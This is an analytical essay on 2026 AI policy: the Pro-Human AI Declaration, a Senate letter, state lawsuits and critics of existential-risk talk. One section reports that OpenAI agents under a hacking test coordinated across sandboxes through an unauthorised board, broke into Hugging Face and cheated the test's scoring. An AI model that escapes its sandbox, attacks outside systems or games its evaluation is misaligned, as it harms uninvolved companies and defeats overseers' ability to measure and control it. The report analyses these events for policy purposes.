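Some of the joint demands are specific enough to turn into law. For example, companies would have to test chatbots before release to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts, and executives could face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm. Others, such as the principle that AI development should create "authentic value", are so vague that a court would struggle to apply them.

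According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of its list of principles. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Not having to accept every principle made the declaration easier to sign, but a legislator can't assume that a given signatory will support a bill based on any one of them.

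### What the principles cover

The Declaration deals very unevenly with the four kinds of harm that a common regulatory response is supposed to reduce:

| Harm | Most relevant principles | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | None by name. Liability for defects and a right to know why a system caused harm might help | A duty to test whether a system treats groups differently |
| Misinformation | Labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work, and a ban on AI posing as human | Anything about whether the content is true |
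| Misuse | Independent safety standards, and liability for inadequate safety controls | A specific duty to stop models from helping with weapons |
| Loss of control | Off-switches, a ban on systems designed to resist shutdown or replicate themselves, review before development, and the superintelligence ban | A way to decide whether a system is controllable |

The Declaration gives the most attention to loss of control, which takes up most of its first theme. It gives less attention to misuse than one might expect. It mentions weapons of mass destruction only to say that nobody should design an AI system to control them, which does not cover a terrorist who asks a chatbot for instructions.

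No principle contains the words "bias" or "discrimination". The closest is Failure Transparency, under which people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible. A woman rejected by a hiring program could try to rely on the principle, but she would first have to discover that the program had treated her unfairly.

The Declaration leaves out discrimination but covers many other present harms. Monopolies, privacy, manipulation and the effects of AI on work all concern the present-harm community, and they also worry many American conservatives. Discrimination had become a partisan subject after Republicans campaigned against the equity rules in Biden's order. The drafters have not explained the omission, but a plausible reason is that they needed to keep both Bannon and the unions. If so, the breadth of the coalition kept out the subject for which the present-harm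 community is best known.

### Signatories and voters

The signatory organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Public Citizen and Common Cause, which have long campaigned on corporate power and democracy, signed alongside PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence. Because anyone could apply to endorse the text, the full list also includes a tutoring company and a travel agent, and its length is weak evidence of political strength.

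Meredith Whittaker and Malo Bourgon both signed the text, which would prohibit superintelligence for now, despite their opposing views on existential danger. Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, had called the danger a "ghost story". Bourgon runs MIRI, whose leaders think AI will very probably kill everyone unless governments intervene. Whittaker may have had the principles on surveillance and monopolies in mind when she signed, and the phrase about "the spirit" allows for that.

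Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, helped draft the text and gave Nguyen a practical reason for the alliance. Her union could have pressed for child safety alone, but several unions, religious organisations and some conservatives together would put much more pressure on legislators.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters about the principles in February 2026. Given two visions of AI, 80% preferred the one in which humans stay in charge, and 10% preferred fast progress with light rules. Trump voters preferred the first vision by 73% to 14%. Of all respondents, 69% agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, and 9% disagreed.

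The gaps are far too wide to be sampling error, but the question's wording contributed to them. The first vision also included protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies, so someone who cared about only one of these had a reason to choose it. The question mentioned no costs, such as slower medical research. None of the published results concerned bias, so the poll cannot show whether a principle against discrimination would have lost the Trump voters' support.

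People can also agree with a statement without caring much about it. A voter can support a ban on superintelligence, for example, but still vote based on food prices. When Trippenbach and colleagues made Americans choose between messages, those about existential risk came last.

At least one member of the coalition soon moved away from the others. In March, Humans First, which had signed the Declaration, gathered dozens of New Yorkers from left and right in a church hall. Exactly a month later, it announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" fighting for an "America First AI policy", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The group could still lobby for the same laws, but Democratic legislators would have less reason to listen.

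Later in 2026 the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty and other organisations launched a more permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, with more than 50 members on four continents. It coordinates policy work, campaigns and cooperation between countries other than the United States and China. Its members include Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on human rights. The coalition's stated goal is AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair", and members who work on discrimination can at least cite the commitment to fairness.

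### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a loss of control over AI agents led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a test of hacking ability, each in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. The agents still communicated with each other through a message board that nobody had authorised, and hundreds of them took part in the break-in.

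METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI to investigate, together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days there in total. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

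This is reward hacking on a much larger scale than in the example Amodei and colleagues had given ten years earlier, an imaginary cleaning robot. It also involved a real company, Hugging Face, which had no part in designing the test.

The attack narrowed a long-standing disagreement between the two communities about evidence. Researchers who worry about loss of control could now start with a system in operation and the people it harmed, as present-harm researchers usually do. Hugging Face also bore a risk that another company had taken. Present-harm researchers know that position well from cases such as job applicants who don't know that a program is scoring them.

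The attack is weaker evidence about extinction. Agents that break rules to get a better score may not be trying to escape or stay switched on. Full loss of control also means that people cannot reliably stop or correct a system, and an attack during a test doesn't establish that. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part, according to the version of the investigators' report on LessWrong. Still, anyone who had called misbehaving agents science fiction now had to explain why this case was different.

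The investigation also gave both communities a reason to want better terms for investigators. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked. A reader on LessWrong replied that the company had demanded "extremely restrictive terms for access" and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as plane crash investigators, required by law if companies refuse.

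METR also called for more thorough investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that outside researchers would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and check whether the developer's remedy addresses it. This could take weeks or months. A bias researcher would want nearly the same powers to find out why a hiring tool scores women lower, so a public body for investigating AI incidents, which Arnold and Toner had proposed in 2024, could handle both kinds of investigation.

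### Three uses of existing law

By late November, public lawyers were using existing laws against AI companies over both kinds of harm, without waiting for such a body.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Eight other state attorneys general had sued OpenAI a month earlier over harm to ChatGPT users, following a suit by Florida in June. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). Their complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage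 suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

The suits depend on different kinds of proof. The eight states need to compare what OpenAI told the public with how ChatGPT behaved, and the histories of people it harmed are central to their case. California has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The existential-risk community's papers may help prove this, because OpenAI will find it hard to call cheating by AI systems unforeseeable when safety researchers, including some of its own, have published warnings about it since 2016.

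The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry may cover both subjects. The commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

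So existing law can at least bring both kinds of harm before a court or a regulator, though an allegation only starts a case and may not lead to a remedy. Deception is a particularly awkward basis for regulating dangerous AI, because a company that openly warns that its models might escape control has deceived nobody, even though the warning doesn't make the models safer.

All three suits also concern past events, and none involves discrimination. Hugging Face still exists and can receive compensation, but the limits of liability for very large disasters would apply to any suit of this kind. An agent that misbehaves only on its developer's own computers may give no outsider a reason to sue.

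### Twenty organisations write to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals asked US Senate leaders for new legislation. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and the media, signed alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the safety research organisation FAR.AI. Half of the organisations, or their sister organisations, had already signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The individuals included Bourgon of MIRI, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act.

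They described three demands as the minimum for a federal law:

1. The government, not the companies, should set safety standards for advanced AI, and companies should have to obey them.
2. Independent evaluators should have to examine advanced models before companies deploy them, including for use inside the company.
3. States should keep the power to add rules of their own.

The demands are much narrower than the Declaration's 33 principles and much easier to compare with a bill. The revised FRONTIER Act, for instance, would leave stronger state laws in force, but it sets no binding safety standards and so does not meet the first demand.

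Unlike parties to a typical incompletely theorized agreement, the letter's signatories stated why they wanted the law. They told the Senate that the most advanced systems pose substantial catastrophic risks, and plausibly existential ones. By signing in 2026, several consumer and democracy groups accepted an account of the danger similar to the one that had led Gebru and colleagues to reject the pause letter in 2023.

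The events of the summer help to explain this, because the signatories based their case on the recent incidents and on whistleblowers' reports, which are easier for a consumer organisation to endorse than a forecast about superintelligence. They also used an argument familiar from other consumer campaigns, which people can accept whatever they think about extinction: technology companies have repeatedly released products that endanger people, so nobody should let them write their own safety rules.

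The letter contains nothing about bias, discrimination, misinformation, surveillance or jobs. It mentions whistleblower protection and more safety requirements for children's use of chatbots, but only as further measures that deserve attention. A bill could therefore meet all three demands without protecting children from manipulative chatbots or applicants from biased ones.

The letter's third demand offers the most to people who work on discrimination, because laws such as Colorado's can survive if Congress leaves the states alone. But the signatories did not say which state laws they meant. A senator could satisfy them on frontier safety by keeping SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then add a clause overriding state rules on hiring software. The letter's general wording would count against such a clause, but some signatories might fight it less hard than a clause that affected frontier models.

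The signatories also did not say which models count as advanced, who would choose and pay the evaluators, or what the evaluators would test for. These omissions are minor in a three-page letter, but they mean that an audit law would still provoke a dispute over how to divide 100 days of testing.

### Six institutes that signed neither document

Six of the best-known American organisations working on present harms signed neither the Declaration nor the Senate letter: the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Data & Society, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). None of them is known to have explained why.

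Some of the six organisations may not have signed simply because the organisers did not ask them or a board was slow to reply. At least one, EPIC, probably knew about the Declaration, because the programme for the New Orleans meeting lists a member of its staff. The programme also lists someone from the American Civil Liberties Union, which did not sign either. DAIR's founder has criticised "TESCREAL", which would be reason enough for DAIR to stay away.

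The six do not avoid alliances in general. The AI Now Institute has published a separate joint statement whose signatories include DAIR, Data & Society, the Center for Democracy & Technology and EPIC, as well as the racial-justice group Color Of Change and several environmental and disability-rights organisations. Three of its signatories also signed the Declaration: the Economic Security Project, the Demand Progress Education Fund and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. Like the few academics who write papers with both communities, these three campaign groups have links to both, and they would be the obvious ones to ask why the others did not sign the Declaration.

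The absence of research institutes matters more than their number suggests. Consumer groups can bring members and lobbyists to a campaign, but researchers who have spent years auditing hiring tools are the ones who know what an audit law must contain. Without them, a clause on discrimination is more likely to be missing or badly written.

### The executives' warnings

The Senate letter went out during a new dispute. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. His posts drew 173 million views within a few weeks. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then called for slower development.

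In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) found it suspicious that tech executives had started talking about the end of the world just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. She did not claim to know what the executives believed, but argued that talk of existential risk was convenient for them either way, because it let them avoid addressing the harms they already cause.

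In his *Prospect* article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball also blamed journalists. He argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate by cultivating the myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that reporters then treated those men as the natural authorities on the danger. When Hinton told a BBC interviewer that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", her only reply was "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thought critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing about the percentages.

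Ball has a point that building a model does not qualify someone to predict the future of civilisation, and the interviewer could have asked what the 10% was based on. But by September the public also had the outside investigators' report on the attack, which did not depend on anyone's high opinion of himself. Ball's argument explains why people might overrate the danger but doesn't show that they do.

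Lennard's complaint is partly about attention, and there is some evidence on that from the autumn. The eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users a month after the warnings, so talk of extinction evidently did not stop them, though they had probably been preparing the case for some time. The lawsuit is consistent with the experiments on distraction, but it is not evidence about cases that busy officials never began.

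A third critic separated the two kinds of danger less sharply. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic accepts that somebody should investigate the Hugging Face attack and that rogue agents are a legitimate worry. But he objects that the argument about superintelligence makes people overlook what flawed systems are doing now. His main example, from a CNN report, is an American military analyst who used a chatbot to write about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot's output falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces had set out to board the ship before officials discovered the mistake.

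That case supports the arguments of both communities. An unreliable product and people who trusted it too much are a standard present-harm diagnosis, and neither requires superintelligence. Yet a clash between two nuclear powers could kill more people than any biased hiring tool. Rules on testing and human oversight in the armed forces would address the problem, unlike a ban on superintelligence or a bias audit.

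Safety advocates also faced attacks from the other direction. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets from the weeks around Coxon's resignation. Critics called safety advocates a "doomer cult", linked them to the "woke left", or claimed that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. Johnston found that accounts tied to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry-backed political groups had produced or spread much of this criticism. Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

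Johnston chose the accounts by searching for people who were already making these arguments, so the study cannot show what share of all criticism came from industry. It also does not prove that anyone coordinated the posts. Johnston notes that some of the critics had no known industry ties, and that a few were on the left and dismissed the fears as hype. Those few agreed with Andreessen Horowitz about extinction but are unlikely to have agreed with it about regulation. A legislator who hears only that the danger is imaginary may not notice that disagreement.

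The digital-rights group Fight for the Future has long campaigned against the use of AI in surveillance and war. In *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), published on the same day as Lennard's article, its director, Evan Greer, wrote that nobody could really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say". But she thought people should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. She wanted strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for the harm they had done and prevent more. She also thought lawmakers should take advice from independent experts and the communities most affected.

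This is very close to the position of the twenty organisations that wrote to the Senate two days later, yet Fight for the Future did not sign their letter or the Declaration, though it did sign the joint statement that AI Now published. The lack of a signature is therefore poor evidence that an organisation thinks the danger is imaginary.

Greer's statement also included two conditions that the Senate letter lacked: new rules should not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. A binding standard for advanced AI could easily do both, depending on how Congress wrote it. An organisation that cares about open models might therefore want to see the text of a bill before asking the Senate to pass one.
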